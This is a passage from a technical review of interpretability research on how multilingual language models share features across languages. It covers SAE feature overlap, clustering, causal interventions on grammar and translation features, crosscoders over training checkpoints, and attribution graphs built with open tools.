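This only partly matches the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues found low overlap in the early and late layers and a peak in the middle. Both studies found that broad sharing declines towards the output, but their results differ for the early layers.

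The two profiles most likely differ because the studies count different features. A feature for commas in an early layer could be active in all 15 languages and count as broadly shared in Llama. In the Haiku study, the baseline of unrelated paragraphs would largely offset it. Andrylie and colleagues have no such baseline because they were looking for frequent features. They also report the number of shared features in each layer, whereas the Haiku study measures overlap as a proportion of the features active on a text. The models, languages and types of dictionary differ too, so both profiles could be correct.

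*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B with a design closer to Anthropic's. It compared the features active at the end of an English sentence with those active at the end of a Russian paraphrase, so the two texts differed in script, language and wording. Across 300 sentences and 62 layers, the average overlap was 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated Russian sentences. The overlap between paraphrases reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declined in the later ones. Only about 10 to 20 features are active on a token in these dictionaries. If each text activates 15, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about eight, and 0.13 means they share three or four.

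Karne also changed one property at a time:

| Texts compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The second row provides a baseline for judging other overlap figures. Even two English sentences with the same meaning had an overlap of only 0.63, so a translation can't reasonably be expected to reach 1. The figure for Serbian and Russian may be higher than for most language pairs because the two are closely related.

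Sharing across languages also peaks in the middle layers when the count is limited to a single topic. *Qwen-Scope* searched for features related to toxic text separately in each language and found that the resulting lists overlapped most in those layers, though the amount of overlap depended on the pair of languages. When a measurement focuses on content, then, sharing tends to be highest in or somewhat before the middle of the model. Counts of very frequent features peak earlier.

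### Clusters instead of directions

All these counts assume that a feature is a direction. Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, dropped this assumption and looked for clusters, of any shape, of similar activation vectors. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three sizes of Qwen3, and GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained mostly on English.

The measurement has four steps:

1. Run 5,000 English and 5,000 Mandarin sentences from Wikipedia through the model and collect the residual-stream vectors at each layer.
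2. Compress the vectors to 50 dimensions and find dense clusters among them. Each token can belong to several clusters to different degrees, or to none.
3. Take 5,000 English sentences with Mandarin translations from another source. For each sentence, add up the memberships of its tokens and rescale the totals to sum to 1.
4. For each pair, add up the amounts that both sentences have in the same clusters.

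If p_en,c and p_zh,c are the two sentences' shares in cluster c, the result of step 4 is:

$$\text{shared mass} = \sum_c \min(p_{en,c},\ p_{zh,c})$$

For example, if the English sentence has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in three clusters and the Mandarin one has 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the shared mass is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.6.

As a baseline, Specht and colleagues shuffled the sentence pairs 200 times to match each English sentence with an unrelated Mandarin sentence, then subtracted the average result. The table gives averages over all layers, except in the last two columns. Layer numbers start from 0.

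| Model | Translations | Shuffled pairs | Difference | Largest difference | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 | 8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 10 |

The baseline of unrelated sentences matters because, in Qwen3-4B, they produced 80 per cent as much shared mass as translations did. Without this baseline, even GPT-2 would seem to share a fair amount between English and Mandarin.

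Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing between the two languages depends on training and is not universal. They present this as a counterpoint to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that different models converge on similar representations of the world. GPT-2 is weak evidence on that question because it has barely learned Chinese and so has few Chinese concepts to share. Its near-zero result is more useful as a check that the method doesn't find sharing where there should be none.

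The gap between Llama and Qwen is more interesting because both handle Chinese. Training data could explain it, but the models also differ in their tokenizers and other design choices, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language mix.

The largest differences came in the first quarter of the layers, earlier than in Haiku or Gemma 3. Specht and colleagues used another language model to label the shared clusters, and those labelled as semantic contributed to this early peak. But many clusters had no label, and punctuation and sentence structure may explain some of the rest of the peak. For example, the translation of a question is usually also a question, while its shuffled partner is often a statement. On average, fewer than half of all tokens belonged to any cluster, so the measurement omits much of what the models represent.

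### What can distort a count

The text used to train a dictionary affects which features it contains. The dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on text that was 74 per cent English and the rest German, French, Spanish and Italian. Ten of the 15 languages that Andrylie and colleagues studied were not listed for that text, yet the five listed languages had fewer language-specific features than the others.

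This may be because a dictionary trained on a lot of English learns many narrow English features, each too rare to pass the 10 per cent cut-off. If it has seen little Korean, it may learn a few broad features that are active on nearly all Korean text and easily pass. But the lack of Korean could also make more features look shared, if the dictionary has to describe Korean sentences with features it learned from English. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to predict. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) studied the effect of language balance by training the models themselves on chosen mixtures of languages, then analysing them with transcoders.

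The definition of an active feature also varies between dictionaries. Qian and Scherrer explain that the Gemma dictionaries set an activation to zero if it falls below a threshold learned for that feature, while the Llama and Qwen dictionaries they used keep a fixed number of the largest activations. In the Llama and Qwen dictionaries, a feature can therefore be inactive on a Thai sentence just because other features were stronger. Gemma and Llama could share features across languages to the same degree and still produce different counts.

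Faint activations could inflate the overlap too. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes from Anthropic, returned to this problem after noticing that translations overlap more when the text is longer. Longer texts might collect more accidental activations. They compared only the first sentences of English and French paragraphs, then only the last ones, which are about the same length on average. The last sentences usually overlapped more, but in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences did. These results suggest that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and they are evidence against accidental activations as the main explanation. Jermyn and Gurnee ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

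When a dictionary splits one concept across several features, both the overlap between languages and the number of language-specific features can fall. Suppose a feature that is active on 15 per cent of French tokens splits into one for articles, active on 8 per cent, and one for verb endings, active on 7 per cent. Neither passes the 10 per cent cut-off, so the count of French features drops by one although the model hasn't changed.

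Finally, translations repeat names, numbers and borrowed words. A date such as 1969 is written the same way in English and French, and often in Chinese. Comparing translations with unrelated sentences doesn't solve this, because unrelated sentences contain different names and dates, so the extra overlap between translations could come partly from matching strings of characters. This is especially likely for English and French, which share an alphabet and a lot of vocabulary. A direct control would be to change the names and numbers in one of the two versions and measure how much the overlap falls.

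The studies of open models deal with these problems to different extents:

| Possible distortion | Deng and colleagues | Andrylie and colleagues | Karne | Specht and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary trained mostly on English | Acknowledged, not controlled | Discussed, not controlled | Not controlled | Avoided: equal numbers of English and Mandarin sentences, no dictionary |
| Activation threshold | Reduced by averaging strengths | Fixed cut-offs | Checked with different levels of sparsity | Reduced by graded membership |
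| One concept split over several features | Top two features removed together, but splitting not controlled | Not controlled | Partly checked with different dictionary sizes | Clusters may also split |
| Matching names, numbers and borrowed words | Small risk, since matches lower the score | Small risk, since features must be active in nearly all examples | Different scripts help with names, but numbers can match | Different scripts help with names, but numbers can match |

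Karne's main pattern held when the dictionary size and sparsity changed, and a similar pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. The difference in token count between Serbian scripts had almost no relation to the overlap, so tokenization is unlikely to explain it.

### Features that are shared by two languages but not a third

A count of shared features also depends on which languages the researchers include. Karne selected features that had a label describing content and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on Serbian. At layer 53, near the end of Gemma 3 27B, these features were inactive on 30 per cent of the Serbian versions but only 7 per cent of the English paraphrases. At layer 16, the gap was much smaller, 21 per cent against 15.

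Script also made a difference, even though Serbian Latin and Cyrillic correspond letter for letter. At layer 53, the features missed 26 per cent of the Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35 per cent of those in Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms a model has seen most often. Russian accounts for 6 to 7 per cent of pages in a large public crawl of the web, and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent. However, the dictionary's training text could produce the same pattern. The selection also favoured English and Russian, because it included only features already active on both. Another, more general feature may also have represented the athlete in Serbian, in which case the miss rate overstates how much meaning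 the model lost.

Even a feature that is active in every language tested may have little influence on the answer. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 features in Gemma 2 2B that recurred across four translation settings with different combinations of languages, and intervened on them to see which ones affected the translation.

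## Testing whether shared features do the same work in every language

A feature can be active on both English and Hindi text but influence only the English answers. For instance, the model's later layers might use a shared plural feature to determine whether a verb is singular or plural in English, but use a different feature in Hindi.

A simple approximation shows what a count of shared features leaves out. Let m be a score for the model's answer, such as how strongly it prefers the right verb to the wrong one. Removing a feature with activation a and direction d changes m by roughly:

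$$\Delta m \approx -a\,(d \cdot g)$$

The gradient g describes how sensitive m is to each number in the residual-stream vector. It depends on what the later layers do with the vector, so it can differ between languages even when a and d are the same. Counting features measures only a, so it can't detect this difference.

To show that a shared feature has the same effect in every language, an experiment has to change that feature in each language and produce the matching change in the answer. The result is more convincing if the researcher chooses the feature and the strength of the change beforehand instead of adjusting them for each language. Other properties of the answer should stay the same, and changing random features should not have the same effect. Removing the feature shows whether the model needs it, while strengthening it shows whether it can cause the change on its own.

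### Number, gender and tense in Llama 3 and Aya

Grammar suits this kind of experiment because many languages mark the same few properties, and it is usually clear which form is correct. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025), Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90 per cent English, and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B. They trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through each model and used grammatically annotated sentences in Aya's 23 languages.

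For each property in each language, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. They then used a more accurate version of the approximation above to estimate which features most affected each probe's prediction, and kept the top 32. Overlap between languages reached 50 per cent for some properties, which means that two lists of 32 had about 21 features in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was similar in the two models for most properties, despite their different training data.

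Brinkmann and colleagues next removed every feature that ranked in the top 32 in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small set of features carried most of the information the probes used.

This is strong evidence about the probes but weaker evidence about the model, because the researchers trained the probes and the model doesn't use them. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the text the model generated.

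A second experiment therefore tested the model's own output in translations between English, French, German and Turkish. The researchers chose one shared feature each for tense, number and gender by inspecting the texts that activated it. They fixed the feature at a multiple of its maximum activation while the model wrote its translation. Activating a past-tense feature, for example, should put the translation of a present-tense sentence into the past. To score the result, they ran the translation through the model again without any intervention and checked whether the probe's prediction had changed.

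A single feature was often enough to change the property, though for some properties it often failed. Other properties rarely changed with it, which is consistent with different properties sharing only 14 per cent of their features on average. Singular number and masculine gender shared 41 per cent, but many languages express both in a single word or ending.

The translation test comes close to showing that one feature has the same function in several languages. Its main weakness is that the researchers had to tune the strength separately for different properties and languages, and some outputs still degenerated. So the same feature can change the tense in both French and Turkish, but it may do so more easily in one language than in the other.

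### A direction learned in one language and tested in others

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided this tuning by learning a direction from one language and applying it unchanged to the others. They tested 15 languages in four models: the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, and mGPT and Tiny Aya, two models of similar size designed to be multilingual.

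Their method, distributed alignment search, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical property. In English, one pair begins "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", so the next word should be "is" or "are". Let b be the residual-stream vector from the first sentence and s the matching vector from the second. The method trains a direction u, of length 1, so that the following swap makes the model predict "are" after the first sentence:

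$$b' = b + \big((s-b)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

The swap changes only the part of b along u. The researchers then apply the English u to an Italian pair, "L'uomo" and "Gli uomini", and check whether the prediction moves from "è" to "sono". If the model stored grammatical number along unrelated directions in the two languages, the swap would have little effect.

They also tested two other constructions. In one, the model has to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. In the other, "I know that she saw" needs an object after it, while "I know what she saw" is already complete.

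Directions transferred to other languages significantly better than in the controls for all three constructions in all four models. One control kept the sentences but scored meaningless continuations, such as "dog" for the singular and "run" for the plural. Another applied a direction learned for one construction to the other two. Transfer between languages with different scripts was also above the controls, so transfer can't depend entirely on shared spellings.

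However, transfer fell significantly as the syntactic difference between two languages grew, at all nine sentence positions that Boguraev and colleagues analysed. They measured this difference using a database of features such as word order. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. Transfer was sometimes significantly higher within families than between them for number and gender agreement, but never for the construction with "what".

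The amount of training text mattered less than Boguraev and colleagues had expected. In mGPT, whose training data is public, they predicted that directions would transfer from languages with more text to languages with less. Instead, languages with strong transfer to others also tended to receive strong transfer. These were usually the languages closest in structure to the rest of the sample. Each correlation covers only 7 to 13 languages, and the researchers call the correlations suggestive.

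The effect of distance is also hard to attribute to grammar alone. Languages with similar syntax also tended to share more tokens and more related words, and the study had too little data to separate these influences. The seven languages tested on every construction are all Indo-European, so only a smaller part of the data can be used to compare very different languages.

### Influential features during the training of BLOOM

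If a model starts with separate features for each language and merges them later, the features that influence its answers should overlap more across languages as training proceeds. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for this increase in BLOOM-1B by comparing checkpoints after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion tokens.

Separate SAEs for each checkpoint would learn different dictionaries, with no simple way to match their features. The researchers therefore used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for all the checkpoints together:

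$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c} W_{enc}^{c}\,x_c + b_{enc}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}_c = W_{dec}^{c}\,f + b_{dec}^{c}$$

Here x_c is the vector at checkpoint c, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one list of feature activations f, which makes it possible to follow a single feature through training.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much each feature helped the model prefer the correct form over an incorrect one. They then calculated the share of that influence at each checkpoint. A detector for English main verbs had 78 per cent of its influence at the first checkpoint and 7 per cent at the last. A feature for relative pronouns, active in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, had about a third of its influence at each checkpoint.

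They also listed the ten most influential features for each language on a test of number agreement, and compared the lists. English, French, Spanish and Portuguese already shared some features at the first checkpoint, slightly fewer at the second and clearly more at the third. Accuracy was about the same at the last two checkpoints, so the model kept reorganising its features after its answers had stopped improving. With only ten features in each list, though, the small dip at the second checkpoint could come from one or two features.

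Overlap was lower for Arabic and Hindi. Most of the features Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation and brackets, which may help the model follow a sentence but are hardly a shared concept of number. Hindi's most influential features contained more information about the object and about verbal aspect, such as whether an action is complete.

That difference may be appropriate. In Hindi, whether the verb agrees with the subject or the object depends partly on aspect, so a feature that carried the subject's number to the verb would often produce the wrong form. A model could have the same concept of plurality in Hindi and English and still need different features to apply it. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the middle layer of a model with about 1 billion parameters, so the concept could be shared at another layer.

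### Features that start a translation

Translation offers a different kind of test, because a feature might make the model translate without representing any particular word or grammatical form. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in Gemma-2-2B-IT, a version of Gemma 2 that Google trained to follow instructions. They used Google's public dictionaries and 98 English sentences with Chinese translations.

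Their search had three steps:

1. They collected the features that were active on at least 60 per cent of the examples at one of three key positions, such as the name of the target language. This left 1,004 candidates.
2. For each candidate, they forced the activation to a high value and recorded how the reconstructed vector changed.
3. They kept features whose effects pointed in almost the same direction. This left 45.

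The researchers then strengthened two of these features, one at a time, while the model translated from English into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. Both changes improved translation quality in all four languages and reduced the share of failed outputs, such as empty answers, refusals and text in the wrong language. With the first feature, failures fell from 19 to 10 per cent for Chinese and from 42 to 29 per cent for Arabic, although the researchers had found the feature using only Chinese translations.

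Strengthening the features also made the model more likely to begin with a phrase such as "Translation:". For Arabic, the share of outputs that did so rose from 46 to 77 per cent. The features therefore seem to help the model start translating rather than choose better words. But every source sentence was in English, so a feature that depended on English input would also have passed the test.

### Twenty-two recurring features and one that transfers

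*Recurrence Is Not Enough* repeated the search on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B in four settings that gradually remove English. The models translated from English into Chinese with English instructions, from Chinese into English with Chinese instructions, and from Chinese into Japanese with instructions in each language. In each model, 22 features recurred in all four settings, though the matching counts are a coincidence.

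The researchers then doubled each feature's activation at the last token of the prompt and, in a separate run, set it to zero. They measured the effect with COMET, an automatic translation quality score that correlates well with human judgements. A feature that starts translation should raise the score when doubled and lower it when set to zero. Only one feature in each model clearly did both in all four settings.

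The table shows these two features and five of the others. Each range covers the change in the COMET score across the four settings.

| Model, layer and feature | Doubled | Removed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, layer 10, 5717 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 | Passes |
| Gemma 3, layer 20, 2456 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 | Passes |
| Gemma 2, layer 8, 2024 | −0.62 to −0.08 | +0.28 to +0.63 | Small effects in the wrong direction |
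| Gemma 2, layer 24, 8119 | −1.13 to +1.80 | −3.07 to +0.84 | Effects reverse when translating into English |
| Gemma 2, layer 25, 348 | −19.72 to −1.96 | −12.07 to +2.96 | Doubling always harms; removal usually does |
| Gemma 3, layer 12, 273 | −6.41 to −1.39 | −19.72 to −10.49 | Both changes always harm |
| Gemma 3, layer 18, 11066 | +0.58 to +0.95 | −1.95 to −0.46 | Right direction, but weaker |

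Most of the Gemma 2 features do as badly as the one in the third row or worse, because their effects are small or change sign between settings. All 22 features had passed a demanding filter in every setting, but 21 failed the causal test. This is the clearest evidence in the open-model literature that a feature's recurring activity is a poor predictor of its causal role.

The Gemma 3 results are less clear-cut than "one in 22" suggests. In every setting, removing feature 273 at layer 12 damaged translation more than removing the successful feature did. Feature 273 failed the test because doubling it also did harm. Both changes would do harm if the model translates best with the feature at its normal strength, and the feature could still do the same work in all the languages.

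Six other Gemma 3 features had weaker effects in the right direction in all four settings. If the test required only that removing a feature lower the score in every setting, 10 of the 22 Gemma 3 features would pass, but only 2 in Gemma 2. Many of these effects are small enough to be noise. Several Gemma 3 features may still do the job together, but the study tested each feature only by itself.

The two successful features also worked well in a wider test with 23 combinations of languages, including Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In Gemma 2, doubling the feature raised the score and removing it lowered the score in every combination. In Gemma 3, at least one of these changes had a significant effect in every combination except Arabic-to-English translation with Arabic instructions.

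The size of the effect varied, but not in a way that suggests English is special. The next table compares translation from English into Chinese with instructions in five languages:

| Language of the instructions | Gemma 2, doubled | Gemma 2, removed | Gemma 3, doubled | Gemma 3, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.40 | −3.29 |
| Chinese | +3.70 | −5.09 | +2.27 | −3.29 |
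| Vietnamese | +3.61 | −4.66 | +1.85 | −4.95 |
| Russian | +1.67 | −2.78 | +1.66 | −4.70 |
| Japanese | +1.57 | −2.60 | +2.50 | −4.58 |

In Gemma 2, the feature had its largest effect with English instructions and its smallest with Japanese ones. Room for improvement doesn't explain this, because the model's normal score was lowest with Japanese instructions. In Gemma 3, the order was almost reversed for doubling. If English were the language in which such features naturally work, both models should show an advantage for English.

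Other checks support the idea that the feature acts as a switch for the task. Without intervention, Gemma 2 failed to produce Chinese on 36 per cent of English-to-Chinese prompts. Doubling the feature cut the failure rate to 22 per cent, and removing it raised the rate to 53 per cent. Doubling the feature had only small, inconsistent effects on summarising text or picking out names in several languages, so it did not make the model generally better at working in those languages.

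The two features that Wu and colleagues highlighted are not among the 42 that *Recurrence Is Not Enough* found for English to Chinese, although both studies used the same model and the same family of dictionaries. The studies examined slightly different positions in the prompt and filtered candidates somewhat differently. Several features may be able to start a translation, in which case the details of the search determine which ones a study finds.

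### Building a direction for a chosen concept

Instead of searching a dictionary, researchers can choose a concept first and build a direction for it. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Stories to Features* for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. They used language models to write stories about both sides of each pair in English, Chinese, Russian, Spanish and German. Each concept vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sets of stories, similar to the steering vectors of Schut and colleagues.

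Both sides have the same number of stories in each language, so whatever is common to all Russian text, for example, should cancel out, leaving mostly the concept.

To test a vector on a language it was not built from, the researchers left out all the stories in one language, built the vector from the rest, and used it to sort the omitted stories. In versions of Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 with 8 to 9 billion parameters, a story about the concept scored higher than a story about its opposite more than 99 per cent of the time for the median pair. This shows that the vector can be used to recognise the concept in a new language, but it is still evidence about the model's activity.

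To test whether the vectors causally affect the output, Scherbakov and colleagues added them to the residual stream while the models answered neutral prompts. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how closely it kept to the topic and how fluently it read. Combined scores averaged about 1.2 at the best settings, so the vectors influenced the output. But at the highest strength, steering towards the opposite concept made 47 per cent of Qwen's answers heavily repetitive.

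We can't tell from these averages whether a vector for honesty works as well on a Russian prompt as on an English one. To find out, a researcher has to apply the same vector at the same strength to translated prompts and compare the results by language. The language of each answer also matters, because if steering makes a Russian answer drift into English, a judge who looks only for honesty could count it as a success even though the vector also changed the language.

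### Whether sharing is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree

The best evidence that languages share features to varying degrees is the steady decline in transfer as their syntax becomes less alike. Boguraev and colleagues found this decline in three unrelated constructions, without adjusting their directions for each new language. The low overlap for Hindi and Arabic in BLOOM fits the same pattern, although that study used a different model and method.

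The translation features are the best evidence for all-or-nothing sharing. One feature in each Gemma model worked in nearly every combination of languages, with or without English, while most other candidates had no consistent effect. The size of its effect did not follow any obvious measure of similarity between the languages. Llama 3's small group of highly multilingual features also supports this reading, since removing that group hurt the probes' performance almost as much as removing four times as many features.

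These results may conflict less than they seem to, because gradual transfer does not require features that are themselves partly shared. Suppose the direction for number is u in English and v in Bulgarian, each of length 1, and that singular and plural Bulgarian sentences differ by an amount D along v. Applying the English swap to Bulgarian then moves the vector along v by:

$$D\,(u \cdot v)^2$$

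If u · v is 0.7, the swap has about half its full effect. This could happen because the model stores number along slightly different directions in the two languages. But it could also happen if each direction combines one fully shared feature with one that belongs to a single language:

$$u = \alpha c + \beta e \qquad v = \alpha c + \beta z$$

Here c is the shared feature, e is specific to English and z to Bulgarian, all three are at right angles, and u · v equals α². Closely related languages would share more of their number direction. Transfer would still decline gradually even if every individual feature were either entirely shared or entirely separate.

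The dictionaries provide some evidence against dividing features into those that serve one language and those that serve all. Brinkmann and colleagues found many features that several languages shared and only a small set that served most languages. For grammar, the evidence therefore better supports the view that languages share both whole mechanisms and individual features to varying degrees. Sharing is closer to all-or-nothing for starting a translation, perhaps because the instruction to translate means the same thing in every language, whereas subject-verb agreement follows different rules in Hindi and French.

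## Circuits traced in open models, and the effect of the training mixture

Intervening on a single feature, such as the one that starts a translation in Gemma 2, shows what that feature causes but not how features combine to produce an answer. A circuit is a set of model parts that carry out a task together, and an attribution graph is one way to trace it. Public software can now draw these graphs for several open models. Researchers have also trained small models on chosen mixtures of languages to test whether shared circuits depend on English.

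### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

As in Anthropic's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features of a CLT stand in for the model's MLPs, and the direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is its activation times the strength of their connection. That strength depends on what s writes, how it travels and what t reads:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\; J^{\ell}\; e_t$$

The symbols have these meanings:

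- d_s^ℓ is the vector that s adds to the output of layer ℓ, with one such vector for its own layer and one for each later layer;
- J^ℓ is a matrix that carries a vector from layer ℓ, at the token of s, to the layer and token of t;
- e_t is the encoder vector of t, which determines what activates it.

J^ℓ would normally depend on the input in a complicated way, because attention does. Researchers therefore freeze attention, and the rescaling before each layer, at their values from the original run. Everything between s and t is then linear, so the formula gives the exact effect in the frozen model.

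Suppose a feature for smallness has an activation of 3, and its outputs at three successive layers contribute 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 to its connection with a "say large" feature. These add up to a connection strength of 0.4, so the smallness feature's effect on the "say large" feature is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. In an ordinary per-layer transcoder, the smallness feature could write at only one layer, and the rest of its influence would have to pass through other features. Graphs from a CLT are therefore usually simpler.

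The graph also includes error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder does not reproduce. These nodes are not interpretable, so a graph dominated by them explains little of the model's computation.

Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer. Influence can pass through several features in a row, so the algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues first ignores the sign of each effect and scales the links into each node to add up to 1. If N is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is:

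$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

If "say large" supplies half of the input to the answer, and an antonym feature supplies 60 per cent of the input to "say large", that path gives the antonym feature an influence of 0.3 on the answer. A typical setting keeps the nodes that together account for 80 per cent of the total influence.

### What the public tools reproduce

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that carries out these steps on open models. Given a prompt, the library traces up to ten of the most probable next tokens back to the words of the prompt. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library for the same purpose.

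| Part of Anthropic's method | Open counterpart in 2025 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Per-layer for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 up to 14B; cross-layer for Gemma 2 2B and a 1B Llama | No cross-layer transcoders for the larger models |
| Direct effects, error nodes and pruning | The circuit-tracer library | No account of why attention moves information |
| Reading and grouping features | Anthropic's interface, also available on Neuronpedia | Grouping still mostly manual |
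| Interventions | Changes to features for one token or throughout a longer answer | No standard way to combine graphs from many prompts |

In a review published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2. They measured the replacement score, the share of influence that comes from the prompt's words rather than from error nodes. CLTs generally scored higher than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters, but not dramatically so. A university group without the resources to train a CLT can therefore still get useful graphs from per-layer transcoders.

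The review also notes that transcoders can break up a geometric structure in the model. Other researchers have found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them by a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a "lookup table" of features for particular combinations of numbers. A transcoder could break up a structure shared by several languages in the same way, and the graph would then contain separate French and Chinese features.

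### The French antonym graph in Gemma 2 2B

The nearest open counterpart to Anthropic's multilingual example is a graph of Gemma 2 2B on the same French prompt, *Le contraire de "petit" est "*. Lindsey and colleagues link to it in their Neuronpedia review, and anyone can open it and inspect the features that contributed to the next token. However, the review doesn't describe those features or report any intervention on them, so the graph is a hypothesis about how Gemma answers and can't yet count as a replication of the Haiku result.

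To replicate that result, a researcher would have to trace the English and Chinese versions of the prompt with the same transcoders and count the features that all three graphs share. They would then take the features for a synonym, or for "hot", from an English prompt, insert them into the French one, and check whether the answer changes as it did in Haiku. As in Haiku, the frozen attention could hide how the model turns "small" into "large".

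Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B the Spanish prompt *Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al* ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). They found one group of features for basketball and another, in layers 17 to 25, that they labelled "Spanish / non-English text". When they set the second group to −2 times its normal activation during generation, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of "baloncesto en la NBA".

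The topic stayed the same while the language changed, which is consistent with the model representing the two separately. But this was a single example, and it is unclear from the label whether the features represent Spanish specifically or any language other than English. If Gemma writes English by default, suppressing general non-English features would produce the same result. Replacing the Spanish features with French ones would be a better test.

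The other test changed the content but used only English. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma gave Austin a probability of 44 per cent. Hanna and colleagues then set the Texas features to −4 times their normal activation and added California features from a prompt about Oakland, at ten times their normal activation. The top answer became Sacramento, at 30 per cent. Neither experiment moved a concept from a prompt in one language to an answer in another, as the most convincing part of the Haiku study did.

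### Models trained on chosen mixtures of languages

Graphs of existing models can't show why a circuit is shared, because researchers rarely know exactly what text those models were trained on. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, first released in November 2025 and revised in February 2026, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models and varied the amount of English in the training data.

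| | Larger models | Smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Parameters | 178 million | 69 million |
| Training text | Web pages | Short, simple stories, translated into each language |
| Amount of text | 3.55 billion tokens | 1.37 billion tokens |
| Share of English | 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, plus one model with none | 20, 50, 70 or 90 per cent |

The rest of the text was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. When English made up 90 per cent of the text, each of these languages made up 2.5 per cent, or about 89 million tokens for the larger models. When English made up 20 per cent, each had about 710 million tokens.

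All the models used the same tokenizer, which the researchers trained on equal amounts of each language. They also trained the CLTs on balanced text, even for models that had seen mostly English. This removes one of the main distortions in counts from public dictionaries. The dictionaries were fairly small, with 24,576 features per layer in the 12-layer models. Their replacement scores were between 0.75 and 0.8, so a fifth to a quarter of the influence in the graphs came from error nodes.

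### Where features serve the most languages

Harrasse and colleagues measured how multilingual a feature is using entropy, much as Andrylie and colleagues did for Llama, but rescaled it to a maximum of 1. A feature split evenly between two of the five languages scores 0.43. The main version of the score uses the 100 passages on which each feature is most active. The researchers then averaged the scores for each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

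In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Harrasse and colleagues call this curve U-shaped, although it is an upside-down U. The pattern appeared at every share of English in the training mixture. Llama-3.2-1B showed it too, except for a jump in the final layer, which they suspect is an artifact of how the CLT was trained.

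The low start of the curve is less certain than the peak, because the early layers looked more multilingual when the researchers used all of a feature's activations instead of only the 100 passages where it activated most strongly. They explain that many first-layer features respond to a single token but also activate on unrelated tokens, because the dictionary has too few features for five languages.

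The weighting also affects the end of the curve. Suppose a late layer has one French feature active on half of all tokens, and 50 fully shared features each active on 1 per cent. The weighted average is only 0.5, even though 50 of the 51 features are shared. Very frequent features in these models are mostly language-specific, so a few of them could account for much of the fall.

The 4-layer models had similar scores across all layers, with no peak. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern emerges only above a minimum model size. These models were also trained on simple stories instead of web pages, so depth isn't the only possible cause of the missing peak.

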